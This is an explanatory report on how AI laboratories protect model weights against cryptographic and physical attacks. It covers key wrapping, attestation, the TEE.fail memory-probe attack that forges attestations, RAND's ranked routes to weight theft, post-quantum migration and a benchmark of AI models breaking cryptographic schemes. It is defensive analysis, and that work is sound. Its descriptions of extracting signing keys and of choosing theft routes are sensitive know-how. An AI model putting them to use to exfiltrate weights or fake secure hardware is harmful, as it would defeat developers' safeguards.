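An attacker who breaks an encryption scheme can read a model's weights only after getting hold of an encrypted copy. Breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would then expose the weights if their key had ever been sent encrypted with one of those schemes, but not if only AES had ever protected the key. For now, states have easier ways to steal a model, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

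### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes. The AES-256 key that decrypts the weights is 32 bytes long and takes about 26 nanoseconds to send over the same link.

Some defences rely on the size of the weights. Anthropic restricts how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold its weights. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief could halve that time by rounding each weight from one byte to half a byte, though the model would then perform somewhat worse.

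RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, describes a heated debate about such limits. Some experts considered them an extremely useful safeguard, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The limits can't stop a 32-byte key from leaking, so they protect a laboratory only if no encrypted copy of the weights has already left.

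### Storage

Disk encryption is the simplest layer. The drive or the operating system encrypts everything it writes with AES, usually in a mode called XTS, which encrypts identical blocks differently depending on their position on the drive. This protects a drive that a thief pulls out of a rack. It doesn't stop an intruder on the running machine, because the machine decrypts whatever it reads.

A second layer encrypts the weight files themselves. Software generates a random AES key, called a data key, for each file. A key management system then wraps (encrypts) the data key with a master key, which ideally never leaves a tamper-resistant device. The wrapped key is slightly longer than the original and can be stored next to the file. To decrypt the weights, a server sends the wrapped key to the key management system, proves its identity and gets the data key back.

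If the master key is also an AES key, the stored copy doesn't depend on public-key cryptography. A thief who took the file and its wrapped key would still have to break AES-256, even if they could break every RSA and elliptic-curve key.

But the data key may be exposed on its way to the server, because the key management system often returns it over a TLS connection. If that connection used only an elliptic-curve key exchange, an attacker who recorded it could break the exchange and read the data key. The recording would be a few kilobytes rather than a terabyte. An organisation may also wrap a data key with someone else's RSA public key, for example to send a partner an encrypted backup. Anyone who copied the backup and the wrapped key could then decrypt the backup by breaking that one RSA key.

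An attacker who can forge signatures can also request the data key, because servers and employees often prove their identity with certificates or signed tokens. RAND cites the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens for Microsoft's cloud. A mathematical break would let an attacker compute the signing key instead of stealing it.

### Transfer between sites

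A laboratory may train a model in one data centre and run it in several others, so copies of the weights travel over links that other companies own. The session's AES keys are held in memory at the two ends of each link, so a spy who taps the cable gets a terabyte of ciphertext but not the keys. Storing that ciphertext costs less than $20 at the hard-drive price quoted earlier, and the spy can keep it until there is an attack that can decrypt it, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

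If the weight files are separately encrypted with AES, an attacker who breaks the link's key exchange gets only ciphertext. If the sender decrypted the files first and relied on the link's encryption, the attacker gets the weights. But software often splits a large transfer across many connections, each with its own key exchange to break. At the rumoured $100 million per 256-bit elliptic-curve key, reading 100 connections would cost $10 billion. An attacker would do better to look for the single connection that carried the data key, which decrypts the files.

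*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, would keep the weights off such links. Any transfer too large for the site's outbound limit would have to go on encrypted physical media. A spy would then have to steal a drive, and breaking RSA wouldn't help decrypt it if the drive's key had been sent separately, encrypted with AES.

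For other traffic between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. This protects against a programming error or a back door in one device, but not against a mathematical break if both use the same key exchange.

### Loading and use

Chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them at a practical speed. On an ordinary server, an administrator or an intruder with full control can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system can't read. The processor encrypts this area's memory with an AES key that stays inside the chip. Nvidia's recent AI chips extend this protection to the GPU.

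The laboratory also needs to know that it is sending the data key to a genuine protected machine. A signed statement called an attestation provides this evidence. In a typical design, the weights load as follows:

1. The processor starts the protected environment and hashes the software inside it.
2. It signs a report that contains the hash and a fresh public key. The signing key is unique to the machine, and the manufacturer has certified it.
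3. The laboratory's key management system checks the signature, the certificates and the hash. It then encrypts the data key so that only the protected environment can read it.
4. The protected environment decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

The second and third steps rely on public-key cryptography. Intel's attestation signatures use P-256, the curve the December rumours were about, while AMD and Nvidia use the larger P-384. An attacker who could compute Intel's root signing key from the matching public key could certify any number of fake machines. The attacker would still have to reach the laboratory's key management system, which may accept only machines on an approved list.

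The next table covers cases where the attacker already has the ciphertext or can reach the relevant system, and only one part of the cryptography fails.

| Stage | Where the key is | If AES fails | If the key exchange fails | If signatures fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Key management system | Stored copies are readable | No effect, unless the data key was sent or wrapped with public-key cryptography | An impostor can request the data key |
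| Transfer | Memory of the two endpoints | Recordings are readable | Recordings are readable, unless the files have their own AES layer | An impostor can pose as the receiving site |
| Loading | Protected environment and GPU | Traffic to the GPU is readable | A recorded delivery of the data key is readable | An ordinary computer can pose as a protected one |
| Use | Inside the processor | Encrypted memory is readable with a probe | No further effect | Altered software can pass as approved and leak the weights |

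### TEE.fail

Someone with physical access to a server can defeat this system cheaply and without any new mathematics. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic between them. The device cost less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came weeks after two related ones.

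The attack works without breaking AES because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't read a value but can tell when it reappears at that address. Intel uses XTS mode, which many disks also use. That is reasonable for a disk, because a thief usually gets a single snapshot, but someone watching memory can see the ciphertext change over time.

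To sign an attestation, the processor repeatedly reads elliptic-curve points from a small table, and a secret number determines which entries it reads. The researchers recognised the entries by their ciphertexts, which revealed the secret number. If the table has 16 entries, for example, each lookup reveals four bits, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. That number and the signature are enough to compute the signing key, so the researchers needed to observe only one signature.

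Researchers took the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports for unprotected computers. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads unprotected while appearing to meet the requirements. A spy who did this inside a cloud company could trick a laboratory into sending its data key to an unprotected server.

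Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't fix the memory encryption of current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but offers no fix, because AMD's design doesn't cover physical attacks. Customers can instead check that a processor is in a secure building, or accept only specific processors they know are in one.

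The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, so a guarded data centre is a substantial obstacle, though how substantial depends on who runs it. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Confidential computing was supposed to make the weights less dependent on the host's security, but the TEE.fail attack restores much of that dependence.

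A break of P-256 could be worse than TEE.fail, a physical attack that yields one machine's signing key, which the manufacturer can revoke. Breaking P-256 could expose the root key, which an attacker could use from anywhere and for any machine that relies on it. Replacing the root key would mean issuing new certificates for all of those machines.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Weights lose value while an attacker waits for a way to decrypt them, because laboratories soon release better models and competitors catch up. RAND points out that securing copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. Much the same is true once another company publishes an equally capable model.

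*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's security and risk disclosures, rates the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic was still offering by invitation only. If that is right, a thief who decrypted Mythos 5's weights today would gain little over downloading GLM 5.3 for free.

Under Mosca's rule, if weights need protection for two years and the laboratory takes one year to replace its vulnerable encryption, recorded copies are at risk only if an attack arrives within three years. With the same one-year delay, recordings of genetic data that must stay secret for 60 years are at risk from any attack in the next 61.

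Some of the dangers of stolen weights outlast their commercial value. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability after a better model appears, and a thief can run it without the developer's safeguards. Old weights may also help attackers find flaws in newer models built in a similar way.

The methods behind a model may also stay useful for longer than the model itself. In a later report, RAND identifies 44 ways to steal such "algorithmic insights" and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. Much of this knowledge probably passes through ordinary email, chat and code-sharing, so after a few years a recording of a laboratory's office traffic might be worth more than a recording of its weights.

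New weights may become much more valuable, though. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a laboratory close to automating AI research. At that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from its use inside the company. A rival government would want the model within weeks or months, so a method that decrypts it only after ten years would be of little use.

### How encryption compares with other routes

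RAND lists 38 routes to stolen weights and estimates how likely each is to succeed for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores for the three strongest classes:

| Route | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
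| Deceiving employees | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Defeating physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For the strongest attackers, 20 of the 38 routes score 5, while flaws in encryption or authentication are among the nine that score 3 or less. RAND calls the ability to break foundational encryption "very costly and quite rare".

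The scores assume a victim with only the standard protections of an average technology company. They also count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching the weights would take further attacks. A wiretap that captures only ciphertext could therefore count. The scores date from 2024, before AI models began to find new attacks. If the undisclosed weaknesses are practical to exploit, the score for encryption is probably too low for a state that knows about them. TEE.fail likewise suggests that the estimates for physical hardware security may be too low, at least for processors that don't protect against a probe.

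RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker and maximum budget | Selected measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur, $1,000 | Encrypt stored weights as far as possible |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist, $10,000 | Hold all keys in a key management system and encrypt transfers |
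| SL3 | Crime syndicate, $1 million, or insider | Use dedicated machines and software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard state operation, $10 million | Use confidential computing and limit output rates in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operation, $1 billion | Isolate stored weights completely and allow no alternative way to retrieve keys |

Encrypting the weights is one of the first steps, and most of the additional security comes from controlling which people, software and machines can use the keys. The main exception is confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in 2024.

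### What laboratories can defend against

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 drafting group now wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

The draft would keep weights on isolated networks and store each AI chip's keys in a part of the chip that the host computer can't read. Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps in current hardware. The memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected environment in the CPU, and commercial designs don't try to defend against physical attacks. The TEE.fail attack exploits both gaps together. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

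Laboratories are still well short of this level. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report places sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together unknown software flaws, outside the scope of the company's protections. Anthropic says no frontier AI developer currently meets that standard. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive, partly because stricter customer checks and other safeguards are closing off easier ways to exploit its models.

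The report lists ten controls, including limits on outbound traffic, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. None of them encrypts the weights, but some rely on digital signatures. For example, employees log in with hardware security keys, which commonly sign with the P-256 elliptic curve. An attacker who could break P-256 and had an employee's public key might be able to log in as that employee, but would still need a second person's approval to access the weights.

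Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype of its main systems working under extreme security, including preparations to operate without outside network connections. The company mostly tested how much these measures would slow its work and did not focus on equally strong physical protection. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and has added goals for the physical security of its data centres. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models.

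### When would cryptanalysis be the cheapest route?

A state starting from scratch would rarely choose cryptanalysis to steal model weights. The rumoured cost of breaking one key, $100 million, is ten times RAND's maximum budget for a standard state operation. If a $10 million operation to recruit an insider works 60% of the time, each success costs about $17 million on average. Cryptanalysis also requires capturing traffic in which the vulnerable scheme encrypted either the weights or the key that decrypts them.

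The comparison changes if the state has already paid for the attack. RAND cites Logjam, a weakness published in 2015. Many servers used the same few prime numbers for Diffie–Hellman, so a state could do one huge calculation for a prime and then decrypt individual connections with little extra computation. If an attack on P-256 worked this way and each further key cost $1 million, decryption would be by far the cheapest route for a state that had already recorded the right connection. RAND estimates that a state with such an ability could use it 10,000 times a year, although each use would increase the risk of discovery.

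An attacker who only decrypts recorded traffic runs little risk of being discovered. Bribery and hacking can fail publicly, so a state might pay extra to avoid them. Forging a login or an attestation is more likely to be noticed than decrypting recordings, and the attacker may then have to get a terabyte of weights past the laboratory's limits on outbound data.

Better security elsewhere would also make cryptanalysis more attractive by comparison. Two-person approval and isolated networks make bribery and hacking harder, but they don't protect against a break in elliptic-curve encryption. If a laboratory reached SL4 but still sent its data keys under P-256, that encryption might be its weakest point. At SL5, however, isolation would leave an outsider with much less encrypted traffic to record.

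An attacker who wants a model's abilities may not need the weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Other attackers train their own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. This requires neither the weights nor their key, though the copy is usually weaker than the original. Anthropic estimates that a successful distillation attack needs roughly 10,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that it disrupted illicit distillation between December 2025 and August 2026, including one case that involved its most capable class of models.

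AI is also making some of the competing routes cheaper. A state with a model like Mythos could run 5,000 searches for software flaws, each on the scale of the OpenBSD search, for the rumoured price of one elliptic-curve key.

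## Which defences hold if one scheme fails?

Most defences protect against the failure of only one kind of mathematics. The best protection for a connection today is a hybrid key exchange, because an attacker has to break both ML-KEM and an older scheme. Signatures, stored data and model weights need other measures.

The table shows which attacks each defence survives. A partial attack here means one that lowers a scheme's security level but leaves the larger key sizes infeasible to break.

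| Defence | If RSA and elliptic curves fail | If structured lattices fail | If AES fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA alone | Holds | Fails | No help |
| Hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve | Holds | Holds while the curve does | No help |
| Larger ML-KEM and ML-DSA keys | Holds | Holds against a partial attack | No help |
| Hash-based signatures | Holds | Holds | No help |
| Key exchange based on codes or unstructured lattices | Holds | Probably holds | No help |
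| Secret keys delivered by hand | Holds | Holds | No help |
| AES-256 instead of AES-128 | No help | No help | Holds against a partial attack |
| A different cipher, such as ChaCha20 | No help | No help | Holds |

### How a hybrid combines two secrets

The most common hybrid on the web joins ML-KEM-768 to the elliptic-curve scheme X25519. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget office memo to federal agencies, describes how such an exchange works in TLS 1.3:

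1. The browser sends two public keys. Kwiatkowski (2026), in *PQ/T Hybrids for TLS 1.3*, gives their sizes as 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 bytes for X25519.
2. The server replies with an ML-KEM ciphertext of 1,088 bytes and its own 32-byte X25519 key.
3. Each side now computes two shared secrets of 32 bytes, one from each scheme. It joins them into a 64-byte string and feeds that into a key derivation function, which uses a hash to produce the session's encryption keys.

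An attacker who breaks X25519 learns 32 of the 64 bytes. The other 32 bytes still have 2^256 possible values, each giving a completely different session key, so the attacker has to break ML-KEM as well. A careless design could weaken this protection by having each scheme supply half of a 256-bit AES key directly, with no hashing. An attacker who broke one scheme would then have only 128 bits left to guess.

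The hybrid is about as strong as its stronger component. If breaking X25519 takes 2^85 operations and breaking ML-KEM takes 2^192, breaking both takes barely more than 2^192.

If the rumours about 256-bit curves are right, X25519 is weaker than it should be but still adds some protection. Someone who found a cheap attack on ML-KEM would also have to pay the rumoured $100 million to break X25519 for each session, which would rule out mass surveillance unless most of that cost was a one-off calculation. A large quantum computer would break X25519, leaving only ML-KEM.

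Vought warns agencies that hybrids bring their own risks and calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Hybrids need few extra resources on the web, where X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction. Complexity is a stronger objection, because the wolfSSL forgery flaw appeared only in copies of the library with additional signature schemes enabled.

Signatures can be hybrid too. The signer produces one signature with each scheme, and the recipient accepts the message only if both are valid. If either signature were enough, an attacker would need to forge only the weaker one. Valsorda recommends that administrators update the remote-login program OpenSSH to version 10.6 and switch to its new keys, which pair ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature.

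### Larger keys

Choosing a larger version of the same scheme is the lowest-overhead defence against a partial attack. If a new attack halved the exponent, as the HAWK attack roughly did, ML-KEM-512 would fall from about 128 bits of security to 64, which a state could break, while ML-KEM-1024 would fall from about 256 bits to 128, which nobody could break. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes to a handshake.

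The NSA already requires the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, in the systems it oversees. Larger keys wouldn't help against an attack whose computing requirements hardly grow with key size, such as the polynomial-time attack proposed against HAWK.

AES-256 gives similar insurance for symmetric encryption. It uses 14 rounds instead of AES-128's ten, so it takes about 40% more computation. In October, *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) told developers not to worry about symmetric key length, but to choose 256 bits if they had to pick. That advice is sound for quantum computers, but the case for AES-256 is stronger for data that must stay secret for decades, because the longer key also leaves room for an unexpected attack on the cipher itself.

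A longer key may not improve security in every respect. In 2009 cryptographers published an attack on the full AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 operations and doesn't work on AES-128. It requires the victim to encrypt data under several keys that are related in a way the attacker has chosen, which well-designed systems never do.

A serious flaw in AES would require a different cipher. TLS 1.3 already includes one, ChaCha20, which has no S-box and mixes data by addition, rotation and XOR. A laboratory worried about AES could encrypt its stored weights with AES-256 and then with ChaCha20, using independent keys, so that a thief would have to break both ciphers.

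### Schemes built on other mathematics

A larger key doesn't help if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, so some defenders want schemes based on other problems. The main drawback is their size. In a NIST presentation, Regenscheid (2026) says the new standards are comparable in speed to existing schemes, but warns that their size may be a serious problem where bandwidth is scarce, as in GPS and communication between vehicles.

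These are the sizes for key exchange, in bytes:

| Scheme | Underlying problem | Public key | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Elliptic curve | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattice | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | Both | 1,216 | 1,120 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattice | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| HQC, smallest version | Error-correcting code | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
| FrodoKEM, smallest version | Unstructured lattice | 9,616 | about 9,700 |
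| Classic McEliece, smallest version | Error-correcting code | 261,120 | 96 |

A typical network packet carries about 1,400 bytes. Even with the common hybrid, the browser's opening message usually needs a second packet, and some older network equipment mishandles the split message. Classic McEliece would need almost 190 packets for its public key, so it is poorly suited to loading web pages.

McEliece suits transfers of model weights well because its key adds almost nothing to the transfer time. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the key takes about 0.2 milliseconds to send, while a terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes. A laboratory could combine ML-KEM, McEliece and an elliptic curve on the links between its data centres with a negligible increase in traffic. Most of the extra work would be writing, testing and maintaining the software.

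HQC is more practical for general use, but it also uses algebraic symmetry to keep keys small, which is the feature that worries cryptographers about ML-KEM. HQC's symmetry is in a code rather than a lattice, and no published attack exploits it to break the scheme.

For signatures, the standard alternative to lattices is SLH-DSA:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 | 64 |
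| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA, largest signature | 64 | 49,856 |

The version of SLH-DSA with the smallest signature needs roughly two million hash computations to sign, though only a few thousand to verify. Signing would be too slow for a busy website, but fast enough for a company that signs one software update a week. SLH-DSA also doesn't depend on collision resistance, so the kind of attack that broke SHA-1 would not by itself let anyone forge a signature.

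Hash-based signatures therefore suit software signing, especially where a device's verification key is hard to change. The NSA's approved list also includes two older hash-based schemes for firmware, LMS and XMSS, but with both, the signer must never reuse a piece of the private key.

### Keys delivered by hand

Two sites can avoid public-key cryptography if someone carries a secret key from one to the other. An attacker who could break RSA, elliptic-curve and all lattice-based schemes would still have to break AES. The difficulty is the number of keys, because every pair of sites needs its own. Ten data centres need 45 keys, and 1,000 organisations would need 499,500.

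Vought tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys but gives no reason. Besides the number of keys, one likely reason is the risk of theft. If the delivered key is the only secret, anyone who steals it can decrypt all traffic recorded while it was in use.

If a delivered key is combined with a hybrid key exchange, an attacker must both steal the key and break the exchange to read the traffic. WireGuard and IPsec, two common ways of encrypting links between sites, can both mix a delivered key with the result of a fresh key exchange. For a laboratory with a handful of data centres, this combination may be the best protection available for weights in transit.

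### Being ready to switch

Cryptographic agility means being able to replace a scheme quickly without rebuilding the system around it. It is the only defence that doesn't require guessing which scheme will fail, but it helps only after someone learns of the failure.

According to Vought, programs should read their choice of algorithm from a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without a new software release. Vought adds that key management systems must be able to create and store the new kinds of key. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants devices to have spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. A small device with just enough memory for elliptic-curve keys may have no room for ML-DSA.

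Supporting several schemes also makes a downgrade attack possible. A browser and a server normally agree on the best scheme they share, and an attacker between them can try to remove the strong schemes from the list the browser offers. TLS 1.3 detects this because the server signs a record of the negotiation, but that check fails if the attacker can forge the signature. Vought therefore wants agencies to be able to restrict devices to acceptable algorithms.

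Certificates raise the same problem. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that even if a device trusts a new post-quantum root key, it is still open to forgery until its owner removes the old one. Removing it cuts off any service still using the old certificates.

Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), advice from a security company, suggests starting with the verifiers that are hardest to update. For web applications, it recommends letting a large hosting provider handle encryption, because the provider can repair many sites at once. A mistake by that provider also affects all of those sites.

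### What no migration can repair

Migration protects only new traffic, so Hurst, Valsorda and Latacora all put key exchange first for data that must stay secret for years.

Files already stolen can't be protected either if the thief also took the RSA-wrapped data key. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that companies should list the algorithms they have used and look for past breaches that involved encrypted data.

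An owner can still replace exposed passwords and API keys, or warn people whose secrets may come out, but nobody can change a patient's genetic data or take back exposed model weights.

### Is the new mathematics too young?

A reasonable objection to moving the world to lattice-based encryption is that it might replace well-tested mathematical problems with ones that AI has only begun to examine. RSA dates from 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, while learning with errors dates from 2005 and its structured versions from about 2010. Cryptographers have had less time to attack the newer problems, and AI has already found a faster quantum algorithm for structured lattices.

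CIRG, the group that reviewed the lattice results, still recommends moving to lattice schemes, because a quantum computer could break the existing schemes far more easily. In case lattice schemes weaken, it recommends larger keys, hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose owners can replace a scheme quickly.

The NSA has kept its list unchanged. In an NSA presentation in March 2026, Stern (2026) said the agency expected no major revisions to the list during the transition. Matishak and Martin report that the December guidance left the lattice standards in place even though Anthropic had published its results two days earlier. Valsorda finds the results reassuring because they show that AI laboratories have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that these results were the best they had found. But that inference covers only what the laboratories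 have published or described.

Age is also a poor guide to a scheme's safety. If the December reports are correct, the weakness in elliptic curves existed for about four decades before AI found it. Some post-quantum schemes are older than elliptic-curve cryptography. McEliece's code-based encryption dates from 1978 and hash-based signatures from 1979.

Hybrids answer most of the objection for key exchange, because an organisation that adds ML-KEM to X25519 keeps the protection of the older mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scheme has a 10% chance of failing within ten years. If the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. They aren't fully independent, because a better AI model or a quantum computer could threaten both schemes, so the chance would be higher than 1% but no more than the 10% risk of using ML-KEM alone.

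The objection is stronger against relying on structured lattices for nearly everything. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use the same ring, so one discovery could weaken both key exchange and signatures. The NSA's list has no general-purpose alternative to either. CIRG's call for more diverse standards, even if they are less efficient, seems the better policy for data that must stay protected for decades, provided the added schemes don't delay the move away from elliptic curves.

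Other governments already allow a wider range of algorithms. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a survey from the mobile industry's trade body, lists France and the Czech Republic among the countries that don't restrict themselves to NIST's algorithms. The European Union plans to select some of its own, and China took submissions for its own standards until June 2026. This reduces the world's dependence on ML-KEM only if the new standards don't also rely on structured lattices. Using different algorithms will also make it harder for systems in different countries to communicate.

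### The official timetable

The United States had sped up its timetable before the December warnings. The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set separate dates for key exchange and signatures. It covers the federal government's most important systems, except national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules.

| Organisation | Requirement or plan | Date |
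|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must use post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Finish moving their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Finish moving its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies' most important systems | Post-quantum key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US government contractors | Comply with federal standards, under a rule still to be written | End of 2030 |
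| British organisations with sensitive data or critical systems | Finish the highest-priority work | By 1 January 2031 |
| US agencies' most important systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| Other US agency systems | Complete the move | 2035 |

The order moved the federal deadline for moving to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030 only for key exchange in the most important systems. Vought's memo still gives agencies until 2035 for the rest. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) overstates the change by reporting that the order moved the federal deadline to 2030.

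According to gHale, the NSA advised operators in December to find where they use cryptography, move to TLS 1.3, set up post-quantum certificate authorities, replace certificates and code-signing keys, update software and firmware, and decide what to do about equipment that can't be upgraded. The NSA gives priority to firmware signatures and to verification keys built into hardware.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) says Britain's NCSC has changed its tone but kept its deadline. Richard Horne, who runs the agency, called for organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to work faster and for most others to take a measured approach.

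Eight companies backed the US guidance on the day it appeared: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their text, published in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), is two sentences long and contains no dates. The later statement by OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful because it commits both to finishing by mid-2027, and earlier for critical systems. That is three and a half years before the US deadline for key exchange, and these companies know what the undisclosed weaknesses are.

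The dates may be optimistic. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, notes that some of the NSA's steps must happen in order, since nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need. Under the executive order, officials must speed up certification, but a shortage of approved products could still delay agencies that are otherwise ready. R Street also warns that treating "immediately" as an order to finish, rather than to begin, would cause outages.

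Hurst cites a discouraging precedent. The White House told agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009 using DNSSEC, which protects the records from forgery. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

### Protecting weights without relying on encryption

A laboratory can also limit outgoing data so that breaking an encryption scheme isn't enough to steal a model. This works if no encrypted copy has already leaked, but how well it works depends on how much legitimate data has to leave. A cluster that generates 100,000 tokens per second for its users, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 400 kilobytes of text per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 29 days to leave. A service generating ten million tokens per second would need to send 40 megabytes per second, and at that rate the weights could leave in about seven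 hours. The defence is therefore strongest for unreleased models with few users, which may also be the ones most worth stealing.

The limit should be set in hardware that nobody can reconfigure remotely. If an administrator can raise it after logging in with a digital signature, an attacker who can forge that signature can raise it too. A forged signature alone also can't satisfy a rule that requires a second person to act on site.

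### Using AI to check the defences

Moving to new schemes requires a lot of new code, and AI can help find the mistakes in it. Valsorda's standard recommendations for cryptographic software now include a review by the best model the developer can afford. The twelve OpenSSL flaws support this advice, since human reviewers had missed some of them for decades.

A machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of errors that a review might miss. The developer writes a precise specification of what the code should do, and proof software confirms that the code matches it for every possible input. Chrome has used elliptic-curve arithmetic with such a proof since 2018. These proofs used to require months of specialist work, so developers wrote them only for small pieces of critical code. Models that can write long Lean proofs should greatly reduce that work.

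A proof that wolfSSL's signature arithmetic was correct would not have revealed its forgery flaw, because the library did the arithmetic correctly on the wrong data. The specification used in the proof would have had to include a requirement that the signature match the certificate's contents.

Researchers have also machine-checked a proof that breaking ML-KEM is about as hard as solving Module-LWE, a lattice problem, if ML-KEM's hash functions behave like random ones. The proof rules out design mistakes that would let an attacker bypass the lattice problem, but not a faster way of solving it.

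## How soon could a practical break come?

Nobody can predict when the next practical break will come, but 256-bit elliptic curves look likely to be broken first and AES last. An AI model might find a better attack that runs on ordinary computers. Engineers might also build a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm, and AI may help this happen sooner by reducing the size of the machine needed. Test scores and past failures are the best guide to new mathematical attacks, while engineering studies give estimates for quantum ones.

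### What AI models can break now

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in four NIST competitions. Practical attacks are known for 49 of the schemes. The other 142 have no known attack fast enough for the test, so the researchers also made weakened versions of them at three levels of difficulty.

A model gets a scheme's source code and two hours to write a program to attack it. The benchmark then runs the program against fresh secret keys. Depending on the scheme, the program must recover the key, forge a message or produce a hash collision. Some tasks only require the program to tell two cases apart, which it must do correctly in at least 17 of 20 trials. Random guessing would achieve that about 0.1% of the time. A scheme counts as broken if either of two attempts works.

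| Model | Schemes with known breaks | Others, easiest version | Others, hardest weakened version | Others, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, with 16 hours | 95.9% | 48.6% | 22.5% | 15.6% |

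The last column overstates how dangerous the models are. In the two-hour tests, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited programming errors in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only two exploited real design flaws. One was in SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, where Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the whole 128-bit key from two chosen messages. The other was in KINDI, a post-quantum scheme whose published security proof contained a mistake.

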